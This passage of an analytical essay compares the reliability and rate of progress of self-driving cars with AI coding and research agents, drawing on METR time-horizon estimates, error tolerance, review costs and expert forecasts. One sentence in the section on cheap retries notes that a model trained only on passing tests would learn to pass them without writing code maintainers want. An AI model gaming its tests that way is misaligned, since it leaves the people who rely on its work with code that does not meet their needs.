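He added that some manipulation tasks are also safety-critical. For example, a robot carrying hot oil near a toddler can't be left to learn by spilling it. For these tasks he relies on common sense, by which he means making reasonable guesses about what might happen without making the mistake first. In his example, a current AI model can use a sign warning of a slippery floor to predict what may happen to someone who walks there, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. But common sense would also help a new self-driving car, so this part of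 the argument explains why 2025 was a better time to start than 2009, not why handling dishes is easier than driving.

Levine also makes driving sound less forgiving than it is. Most driving errors end harmlessly. A car that drifts in its lane can steer back, and its developers can train on the recording. The exceptions are rare, serious errors, which are too dangerous to let a car make in order to learn.

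Patel objected that millions of people already used chatbots without any obvious flywheel. Levine answered that developers watch how their models behave and adjust them, so there is already a flywheel with people in it. He also thought that a robot's mistakes are easier to learn from. Anyone can see a badly folded T-shirt, but a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. A low-stakes mistake is therefore useful for learning only if somebody or something detects it, as a test does when code fails. An invented citation that no reader looks up isn't useful for learning, even if its author tolerates such mistakes.

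Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, has put the idea into practice. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a method in which robots attempt a task on their own and people step in to correct them. The developers use the attempts and corrections to estimate how each action affects performance, and train the robot's model on those estimates. The trained robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso.

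RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Physical Intelligence model ran a laundry robot at a cleaning business and worked by itself 92 percent of the time. The figure comes from Physical Intelligence and doesn't show how quickly the robot improved, but it shows how little reliability this job requires. The robot needed help for about five minutes in every hour, which an employee working nearby can provide. A taxi that needed sudden help for five minutes an hour would need a driver for the whole hour, because nobody could predict when it would need help.

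### Retrying what is cheap to check

Software developers can use the same mechanism on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. If a model solves a hard coding problem once in 100 tries, a thousand tries give it about ten successes to learn from, and the 990 or so failures use only computing time. A car that practised a difficult manoeuvre this way on a public road, with the same success rate, would fail about 990 times in traffic.

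Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering) that when a task is easy to check, developers can train an AI on it, and the AI can check its own work during use. The AI writes tests, changes its program, runs the tests and repeats this until the budget runs out. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so the AI can correct it. Several AIs can write separate tests, which makes it less likely that one oversight ruins the project.

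Greenblatt thinks that checking during use matters more than checking during training. By his account, AI systems do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only their developers can score during training. The gap is smaller between tasks that only developers can score and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, retrying during use helps more than practising beforehand, and a driver can't retry the same moment of traffic.

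He tried this on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the horizon at 50 percent success was between a month and several years for coding tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He expected it to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90 percent success. If the horizon is two working years at 50 percent success and two working days at 90 percent, then cutting the failure rate fivefold,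 from 50 to 10 percent, makes the horizon 250 times shorter.

Someone who can accept failure half the time could therefore hand over projects that last years, while someone who needs a 90% success rate would be limited to jobs of a few days.

Retrying a failed project helps the first user much less than it would if failures were random. With random failures and perfect tests, four attempts at 50 percent would bring the success rate to 94 percent. But Greenblatt notes that the 50 percent mostly reflects differences between tasks, since the AI can do some of them and not others.

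Retrying also helps less when the work depends on judgement or when each check takes a lot of time or money. Greenblatt gave the AI a research problem on which people had already made a lot of progress, and it advanced the work by between a few days and a little over a week. The AI was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. Even for ordinary code, the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. A model trained only on such tests would learn to pass them rather than to write code that maintainers want.

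### Why customers pay for work that often fails

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows how much people will use a system that fails more often than it succeeds. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that this rose from 23 percent in March, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may explain part of the increase. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for running models.

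The median researcher nevertheless used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This spending can be worthwhile because a failed attempt costs little if the researcher notices it. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's time is worth $200 an hour, each task takes three hours, and describing a task and checking the result takes 20 minutes.

| Success rate | Work saved per attempt | Saved after 20 minutes of checking | Attempts a day needed to justify $2,400 | Time spent on them |
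|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 41 minutes | 21 minutes | 34 | 11 hours |
| 46% (October) | 83 minutes | 63 minutes | 12 | 4 hours |

A researcher could justify the spending in half a working day at the October rate, but at the March rate checking alone would take more than a full working day. This difference may help explain why use grew so fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put median spending at just over $600 a day in mid-August, and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that use had recently been roughly doubling every month.

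High spending doesn't prove that the agents are worth it, since OpenAI sells them and has reasons to use them heavily. Some of its researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention, which reduces the saving.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, worked out how often an AI must succeed for trying it first to be worthwhile in other professions. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. If the expert redoes every unsatisfactory version from scratch, trying the AI first takes 4.5 + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes, where w is the share of versions that are good enough. This saves time when w is above about 28 percent.

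GPT-5 succeeded 39 percent of the time and made experts 1.12 times as fast with one attempt and 1.39 times as fast if they kept asking for new versions. The older GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time and slowed experts down, even more so when they retried. Retrying saves time only if the success rate is high enough for the first attempt to save time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which would be at most about 2 percent of all its work, and reviewers would have to catch these mistakes.

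Review soon takes up the most time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if failures took no time to fix, GPT-5 could have made this work at most 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing. He also warns that some of the apparent time savings come from checking too little. In one experiment he discusses, consultants with AI finished a task 30 percent faster than those without, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using AI was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes.

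Lijo's model of checking shows another advantage of knowledge work over driving. In the model, a worker looks for errors until the chance of finding one is too small to justify another minute of checking. If finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, and missing one loses ten hours, raising the AI's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task. The customer benefits from that improvement even though the AI still needs a reviewer. A taxi company gains very little from the equivalent improvement if the car still needs a driver, because it pays the same wage. It has to fund several such improvements before it saves any labour.

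Early customers also bring in money and data. In September 2025, Patel put the AI companies' combined revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion a year and estimated that their models did only about a thousandth of all knowledge work by value. When a programmer rejects, corrects or reverses an AI's change, the AI company can learn from it if the customer's contract allows.

Coding agents can also help build their successors. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Even an unreliable coding agent can speed up work on a better one, which an unreliable self-driving car can't do for its engineers.

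### What simulation, test drivers and supervised miles lack

Developers of self-driving cars have always been able to learn from mistakes as well as from good driving. A simulated car can crash a million times without hurting anyone. On real roads, a test driver can take over before an error becomes a crash, and the developers get a record of what the car was about to do and what the person did instead. Physical Intelligence collects the same kind of correction from the people who help its robots. Tesla's customers drive millions of miles with its supervised system and provide such corrections unpaid. If a critical takeover happens every 300 miles, a million miles produce more than 3,000 takeovers.

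These are tolerated mistakes, and they considerably weaken Levine's contrast between dishes and driving. But each source has gaps that cheap, checkable software tasks mostly lack.

Levine told Patel that a system can use experience it generates for itself to rehearse and compare possible actions, but can't get new information about the world that way. Somebody has to put that information into the simulator. If its designers never thought of a construction crew waving cars through a red light, the simulated car won't practise for it. Simulated pedestrians also behave as the designers or their data predict, but real ones may respond differently to a hesitant car. A coding agent has this problem less often because it can usually practise with the programming language and tools it will use in real work.

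Test drives expose the car to real traffic, but paying test drivers to find errors becomes more expensive as the car improves. Suppose the car makes an error that would cause a crash once every 8,200 hours, as often as people in the IIHS study crashed. Finding 100 such errors would take 820,000 hours, or about $25 million in wages at $30 an hour. If the errors became ten times rarer, finding 100 would cost about $250 million. Developers also can't see what would have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over. The car might have braked in time, and they have to go back to the simulator to find out.

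Using customers instead of paid safety drivers saves a company their wages, but customers' takeovers are harder to interpret, since a driver may take over out of impatience rather than danger. Customers also have to keep watching, which people do badly when a system rarely fails and which means the system saves them little labour. The company therefore can't earn as much from it as it could from a driverless taxi.

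Developers also cannot repeat a real moment of traffic. A coding agent can restore the same files, try a thousand different solutions, and run tests to see which ones worked. A car gets one attempt before the other vehicles move on, and developers can only use simulation to see what would have happened if it had made another choice.

Tesla's experience also suggests that many tolerated mistakes aren't enough to make a system reliable. In mid-2025, after customers had supervised Tesla's system for years, it still went only a few hundred miles between critical takeovers. Waymo had a far smaller fleet, but its cars were already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The two companies use different sensors, and Waymo confined its cars to areas it had mapped in detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning from mistakes. It still counts against the idea that the company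 that can tolerate the most mistakes will become reliable first.

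## Driving and software measured at the same success rate

The argument from self-driving cars compares when products arrived. That timing depends on both how well a system works and how well its users need it to work, so we have to separate the two to find out how much of the difference in timing is due to error tolerance.

### Holding the success rate fixed

The usual way to remove a confound is to hold it fixed. To compare the surgeons at two hospitals fairly, for example, we would look only at patients who were equally ill. For driving and software, we can choose one success rate and measure how long a task each kind of system can complete at that rate.

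Time horizons allow driving and software to be compared at the same success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are measured for software. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. An AI agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person.

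If error tolerance were the whole reason for the delay in self-driving cars, driving and software systems measured at the same success rate should look about equally advanced and improve about equally fast. A failed drive would still have worse consequences than a failed program, but the reliability that users demand would no longer affect the measurement, so any remaining gap would need another explanation.

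### METR's estimate for driving

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) comes closest to such a test. It compares time horizons for software, science questions, mathematics contests, computer use by screen and mouse, and driving.

METR had no set of driving tasks to time people on, so it estimated the driving horizon from the average distance between disengagements for successive versions of Tesla's supervised system. The data came from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two tracking apps. METR dropped versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at a one-hour task. Finally, it multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, about 0.69.

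The last step is necessary because the average time to a failure is longer than the time at which the chance of failure reaches one half. If a car fails at a constant rate, once every M hours on average, its chance of driving t hours without a failure is e^(−t/M), which equals one half when t = M·ln 2. Suppose a car averages 80 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. The city miles take 80 minutes and the highway miles 40, so the average interval is two hours and the 50 percent horizon is about 83 minutes.

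METR found that the driving horizon doubled about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year). Horizons for software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. Over three years, a 20-month doubling time makes the horizon 3.5 times longer, while a four-month one makes it 512 times longer.

Driving and software were much closer in time horizon than in rate of improvement. Preliminary results from the same project put Tesla's driving at roughly the same horizon as software, which was then about an hour and a half.

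The similar time horizons of driving and coding software support the objection about error tolerance. In mid-2025, a Tesla and a coding agent could each do about an hour and a half of work before the chance of failure reached 50%. Programmers gave the agent tasks and checked the results afterwards, but the Tesla's owner had to watch the road for the whole drive. In the invented coding example, reviewing an hour of work took 15 minutes, whereas supervising an hour of driving takes an hour. The same horizon could therefore save a programmer most of their time but save a driver almost none. Regulation and the price of cars may also have contributed to the difference in use. But if the horizons really were similar, the difference can't be explained just by the driving software being less capable.

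Users' lower tolerance for driving errors is a weaker explanation for driving's slower growth. METR applied the same 50 percent success rate to driving and software, and driving still improved about five times more slowly, so users' demands can't directly explain the difference. They may explain it indirectly, because developers learn faster when mistakes do less harm. Other features of driving, such as the small computer in the car, may also matter.

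A wrong click rarely hurts anyone, yet METR found that time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. High error tolerance therefore doesn't guarantee a long horizon. In one of the two computer-use tests, more than 75 percent of a sample of failures included inaccurate clicks. However, computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons, roughly two years behind them, while driving horizons were growing much more slowly than any others METR examined.

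### How far to trust the driving figure

The Tesla owners in the data chose to take part and chose when to switch the system on. If they used it mainly on roads they knew it could handle, METR's horizon is too long. But many disengagements aren't errors, since an owner may take over to change route or because the car is too slow, and counting these makes the horizon too short. If we count only critical takeovers, which happen roughly every 300 miles, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 5.2 hours. METR's horizon could therefore be several times too long or too short, and "roughly the same as software" is about as precise as we can be.

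The assumed speeds matter less. Using the AAA Foundation survey's average of 31 miles an hour instead of METR's combined average of 40 would make the horizon about 30 percent longer and would not change the growth rate.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level because a bias distorts it only if the bias changes over time. The bias could have changed here, since owners may have tried the system on harder roads as it improved, which would hide some of the improvement. If this hid one doubling over three years, the true doubling time would be about 13 months instead of 20. In the preliminary results, the driving horizon grew sixfold in three years, which is a doubling every 14 months. Even at these faster rates, the driving horizon grows much more slowly than software's.

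A more serious weakness is that METR had no usable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla. For software, METR used the best model from any company at each date, but for driving it followed only Tesla. We don't know how fast Waymo's horizon grew, so the 20-month doubling time may apply only to Tesla.

METR mentions that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though it isn't clear what Waymo counted. If we take this to mean 2,000 miles at 30 miles an hour, the 50 percent horizon was about 46 hours in 2017. That is longer than any horizon METR has reported for a public model on software, and it came years before driverless taxis earned significant revenue. If Waymo's claim is even roughly right, it supports the objection better than the Tesla data do, because by this measure Waymo's cars were more reliable in 2017 than coding agents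 are now but still not reliable enough to sell.

The comparison is also between real driving and artificial software tasks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because benchmark tasks take little effort to run and score, and developers can train on similar ones. AI could therefore improve faster on benchmarks than in ordinary office work.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest this isn't the main reason for the gap. Its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did in METR's original software tests, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings in the length of tasks the agents can complete, or one every four months. Better delegation may explain part of the rise, but the agents' true rate of improvement would have to be one-fifth as fast to match Tesla's.

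Finally, each doubling on the software scale doesn't add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly four of software's doublings fell between 2 and 30 minutes, so its past growth overstates how quickly the systems improved. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and their horizons have kept growing quickly since.

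### What happens at stricter success rates

Few customers would accept a product that fails half the time without a check, so we also need to know how the horizon shrinks at higher success rates. If failures come at a constant rate, the calculation is short. The chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−t/M). Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives t = M·ln(1/q). Since the 50 percent horizon, T50, is M·ln 2, the horizon at success rate q is

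T(q) = T50 · ln(1/q) / ln 2

If a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the task length it can complete 80 percent of the time is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and the length it can complete 99 percent of the time is 1/69 of that horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested this model for AI tasks in general, reasoning that a longer task has more steps and the system can fail at any of them.

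Measured horizons shrink faster than this as the required success rate rises. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that when the best model had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour, METR put its 80 percent horizon at around 15 minutes, a quarter as long. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long.

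One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making the tasks a little shorter doesn't help much with the ones a model can't do at all. If a model always failed at one task in ten, whatever the length, it would have no 99 percent horizon.

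Epoch AI extended METR's curve to 99 percent using odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50 to 80 percent success raises the odds from 1 to 4, and the horizon became four times shorter. Going to 99 percent raises the odds to 99, so the horizon should become about a hundred times shorter, falling from one hour to less than a minute. With the average slope in METR's original tests, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.8, so the 99 percent horizon is about 1/200 of the 50 percent horizon.

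*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table converts the 27-hour horizon to other success rates in the three ways just described.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Epoch AI's odds rule | METR's average slope |
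|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 33 seconds |

The three methods agree fairly well at 80 percent but differ threefold at 99 percent, and nobody has measured which is most accurate. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If design mistakes made 1 percent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect system would score only 99 percent.

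METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, since the trends at 50 and 80 percent have been very similar. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this for real work. He compared an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which he extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with data OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. His extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

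Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since 26.7 hours at 80 percent is three to five times what the table gives. Another part may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of assignments were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. But employers have to deal with vague and impossible assignments too, so a 12-minute horizon is a better guide to what OpenAI's researchers could hand over at 80 percent success than a horizon of several hours.

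Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. She tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark scores.

### Consistency on easy questions

Long software tasks are a poor place to look for rare failures, because even the best models still fail at them often. Easy questions are better, but a single try at each one doesn't show whether the model would answer it correctly every time. Suppose a model answers 98 percent of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 2 percent, it will score 98 percent every time it takes the test. If it instead has a random 2 percent chance of failing each question on each try, it will get only about 82 percent of the questions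 right ten times in a row.

A user who tried each question only once would see a success rate of about 98 percent in both cases. In the second case, the user would not discover most of the questions the model gets wrong at least once in ten tries.

The same example shows how the 99 percent row of the horizon table could mislead. If each question takes a person one minute, a model with a constant failure rate and a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours should fail about one question in 2,300. The invented model fails one in 50, about 47 times as often. It could still have a 27-hour horizon on software if the questions need a skill that software tasks rarely test, such as interpreting a picture. Driving is largely short, easy work that depends on vision, so a long horizon on difficult software tasks may be a poor guide to how reliably a model drives.

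### How far software is from a human driver's record

Software agents would match the reliability of a human driver in about March 2029 if their 50 percent horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. People in the IIHS study drove about 8,200 hours per crash. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a 50 percent horizon of about 5,700 hours, 210 times the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for software agents. A 210-fold increase takes about 7.7 doublings, or 28 months.

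This comparison is only an illustration, mainly because driving hours differ from software hours. A driver's 8,200 hours consist of thousands of separate trips, and a mistake on one trip usually has no effect on the next. METR would not count these trips as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A 5,700-hour software task would be a single project that takes a person nearly three working years, in which early decisions affect all the later work.

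We could instead require an agent to do one-hour tasks with only one failure in 8,200. With a constant failure rate, this would still take 28 months. With METR's average slope, the 50 percent horizon would have to reach about 33,000 hours, which would take 37 months.

A software task counts as failed whenever the result doesn't pass, while a driver's record includes only errors that ended in a crash. If we counted only software failures as serious as a crash, agents might already be much closer to the driver's record. People also fall far short of that record on METR's tasks. Epoch AI points out that the people METR paid succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, although many of their failures came from giving up or lacking the right expertise.

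The starting point is also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress. METR's newer tasks extend the range it can measure, but long tasks remain expensive to time.

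ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the estimated wait by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. The larger risk is that the trend itself changes. If the doubling time returned to the seven months METR first reported in 2025, the wait would be 54 months instead of 28.

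### The march of nines

Karpathy described progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes the same amount of work. He told Patel that a product has many separate "pockets of behavior that need patching".

With a constant failure rate, each extra nine of reliability requires a horizon ten times longer, or about 3.3 doublings. We can therefore convert METR's doubling times into months per nine and compare them with the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

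| Basis | Months per nine |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla, 2017 to 2022 | 20 to 30 |
| METR's trend for Tesla, to 2025 | about 66 |
| METR's trend for software, November 2026 | about 12 |

The two figures for Tesla differ by a factor of two or three. Karpathy was unsure how many nines his team had achieved, and he may have been thinking of particular functions, such as recognising traffic lights, rather than whole drives. The figures also cover different periods. If both are right, Tesla's later nines took longer than its earlier ones, which would count against the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work.

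But Karpathy's claim is about work, while the table shows time. The two are proportional only if a company puts in the same amount of work every year. In that case, equal work per nine gives a constant doubling time, so the march of nines and METR's exponential trend describe the same pattern. If a nine arrives every year while yearly effort triples, each nine takes three times as much work as the last, even though the nines are evenly spaced in time.

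This matters for software because investment has grown so quickly. Patel expected the world's supply of computing power for AI to grow tenfold in a year or two. If steady progress depends on inputs that keep multiplying, each nine requires more input than the last, and progress will slow when the inputs stop growing. The trend over calendar time doesn't show whether progress depends on inputs in this way.

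There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the claim. Suppose failures come from many situations, and developers fix the most common one first, then the next. If each situation is a fixed percentage rarer than the one before, cutting the remaining failures tenfold always takes the same number of fixes, and Karpathy is right. But frequency may fall more slowly. If the 10th most common situation is 1/100 as frequent as the first, and the 100th is 1/10,000 as frequent, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last. A company could avoid this only with methods that fix many situations at once, as a model with better general understanding might.

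To test the claim, a company would have to record failures on the same kinds of road or programming task for several years, along with the engineering hours and computing power it used. If Karpathy is right, plotting the number of nines against the total work would give a straight line. A curve would prove him wrong, flattening if later nines took more work or steepening if they took less, provided that the company hadn't moved to easier or harder tasks along the way. Waymo and Tesla may have these records, but neither has published both its failures and the work it took to reduce them.

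The number of months it takes to add a nine of reliability also determines how much delay a low error tolerance causes. Suppose a system completes a task half the time, but its users require 99 percent. Assuming a constant failure rate, its time horizon must double about 6.1 more times. That would take 22 months at software's current rate and about ten years at the rate METR estimated for Tesla.

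The effects of error tolerance and the rate of improvement therefore multiply, so we can't neatly divide the delay into a share for each. In this example, the whole ten-year wait would disappear if drivers accepted failure half the time. More than 80 percent of the wait would disappear if driving improved as fast as software, even if users still insisted on a 99 percent success rate.

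## Whether driving is a harder or an easier test for general systems

A general system is one AI model that people use for many unrelated kinds of task. Forecasters disagree about what self-driving cars show about the progress of such systems. Some consider driving an easy test because most adults can learn it, and they conclude that a machine that can't drive must be far from general. Others consider it a hard test because it requires more reliability than most desk work, so they treat slow progress with cars as weak evidence about programming or research. Neither may be harder overall, since driving tolerates fewer errors but knowledge work covers a wider range of tasks.

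### The case that driving is easier

In 2019 Brooks called a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence", meaning that human-level AI can't arrive before the first machine that drives as well as a person. Brooks relied on a forecast by Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that experts whose average forecast for human-level AI was 2099 were wildly optimistic. Urmson's range ends in 2069, so the bound alone allows human-level AI well before 2099. Brooks expects it later because he thinks driving needs only a small part of human intelligence.

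The logic is valid, but the date is doubtful because Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, and he expected small deployments within five years. When a reader pointed this out, Brooks replied that the early cars would work only in limited areas and would not reach Level 5, the industry's term for a car that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a person can. That was a fair reply, but the argument shows only that human-level AI can't arrive before a machine first has that skill. Even a perfect driving program would then take decades to spread, because people replace their cars slowly.

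The argument also works in reverse. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, it could drive in 2035, and a forecast that Level 5 will arrive in 2050 would be wrong. Brooks showed that a long wait for Level 5 is incompatible with early human-level AI, but he did not show which of the two forecasts to give up.

Brooks's bound also applies only to a machine that can do everything a person can. Many people can't drive because of epilepsy or poor eyesight, yet they work as programmers and lawyers. An AI system that reacted too slowly for traffic would fall short of that standard but could still do much of their work.

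In late 2025, the writer Yarrow Bouchard similarly argued that there was no plausible reason for self-driving to remain unsolved if general AI was imminent. Waymo had about 2,000 cars, although it had announced deals in 2018 for up to 82,000. Its cars drove only on selected streets, using detailed maps and help from remote staff. General Motors had closed Cruise, and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. Tesla had years of data from a huge fleet, but its progress was still slow. Bouchard took this as evidence that current AI methods handle rare situations poorly, which would also limit them in complex office work.

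Later events have weakened part of this case. Bouchard suspected that Waymo's engineers were adapting the software to each neighbourhood by hand, which would not scale. But Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities by the end of October, according to Joshua Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It had needed more than five years to expand from Phoenix to the first six. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short company posts, records that Dallas took six months to go from its first public riders to a service open to everyone. San Diego and Tampa took about six weeks, according to dates in Compton and a later *From the road* post. These figures leave out the mapping and testing that came before the first riders, but Waymo could hardly have expanded this fast if its engineers had to rebuild the software for each city.

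Bouchard's claim that the service is limited is better supported. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet and service areas in September. The fleet estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars. The areas listed for 12 cities cover about 3,900 square kilometres, roughly the size of Rhode Island, so the service is still far from Level 5.

The cars also still need help. Hubbard reports that remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes, which is a guess, the staff spent about 147 hours a day helping more than 2,100 cars. That is about 18 full-time shifts, far less work than driving the cars would take.

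### The case that driving is harder

Christiano doubts that driving is an easy problem that AI should solve well before it can do an engineer's job. Evolution has made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so he thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. A 16-year-old may learn to drive in 50 hours of practice, but has already spent some 80,000 waking hours seeing and moving.

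Recent progress in mathematics supports Christiano's doubt. Axiom's AI agents translated a 15,000-page proof into Lean in 24 days. Few people could even help with that work, while most adults can drive, so the number of people who can do a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

The other reason to call driving harder is that it tolerates fewer errors. By METR's rough estimate, a Tesla and a coding agent had similar time horizons in mid-2025, but only the Tesla needed someone to watch it the whole time. This kind of difficulty depends on how people use the system, because adding review can make a task more tolerant of errors without making a scene any easier to perceive.

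In 2016 Christiano gave a 60 percent chance that self-driving ride services would reach ten US cities by July 2023. After losing his bets, he thought 30 to 40 percent would have been a better estimate given the same evidence, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. He decided to trust sceptical forecasts somewhat more, but called this a small change.

One failure should change your trust in a forecaster only a little. Suppose you trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave the cars a 60 percent chance of success while the other gave them 30 percent. They therefore put the chance of failure at 40 and 70 percent, so if the cars failed, your trust in the second forecaster should rise from 50 to about 64 percent. Repeating the same failed prediction a dozen times doesn't justify a larger change, because every prediction was about the same event.

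In 2023 Christiano also gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thought he should have given self-driving cars about the same probability. People who worked on self-driving had told him that his forecast for cars was far too optimistic, but the AI researchers he most respected thought that 30 percent by 2033 was too low. If these researchers are as right about AI as the self-driving experts were about cars, the history of self-driving is a reason to expect faster AI progress than Christiano did.

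His revised forecast for cars was much closer. In July 2023 he expected ten of the 50 largest US cities to have a service in about two and a half years. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) counted 11 Waymo cities, of any size, in August 2026. Waymo had served only six metropolitan areas that February, so it passed ten about three years after the deadline in his original bet, but within months of the date he gave in 2023.

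### Strictness and breadth

Karpathy's remark that driving is one of thousands of things people do is about how broad a job is, not how much error it tolerates. Both narrow and broad jobs can have high or low error tolerance.

| | Narrow: one kind of task | Broad: many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: users accept few errors | Driving a taxi through a city | Running a hospital's computer systems with nobody approving the commands |
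| Lenient: users accept many errors | Folding laundry | Drafting code, letters and research summaries for a person to review |

Other things being equal, a job gets harder as it becomes stricter or broader, so running the hospital's systems is the hardest of the four and folding laundry is the easiest. The table doesn't show whether driving is harder than reviewed office work, because driving is stricter but narrower.

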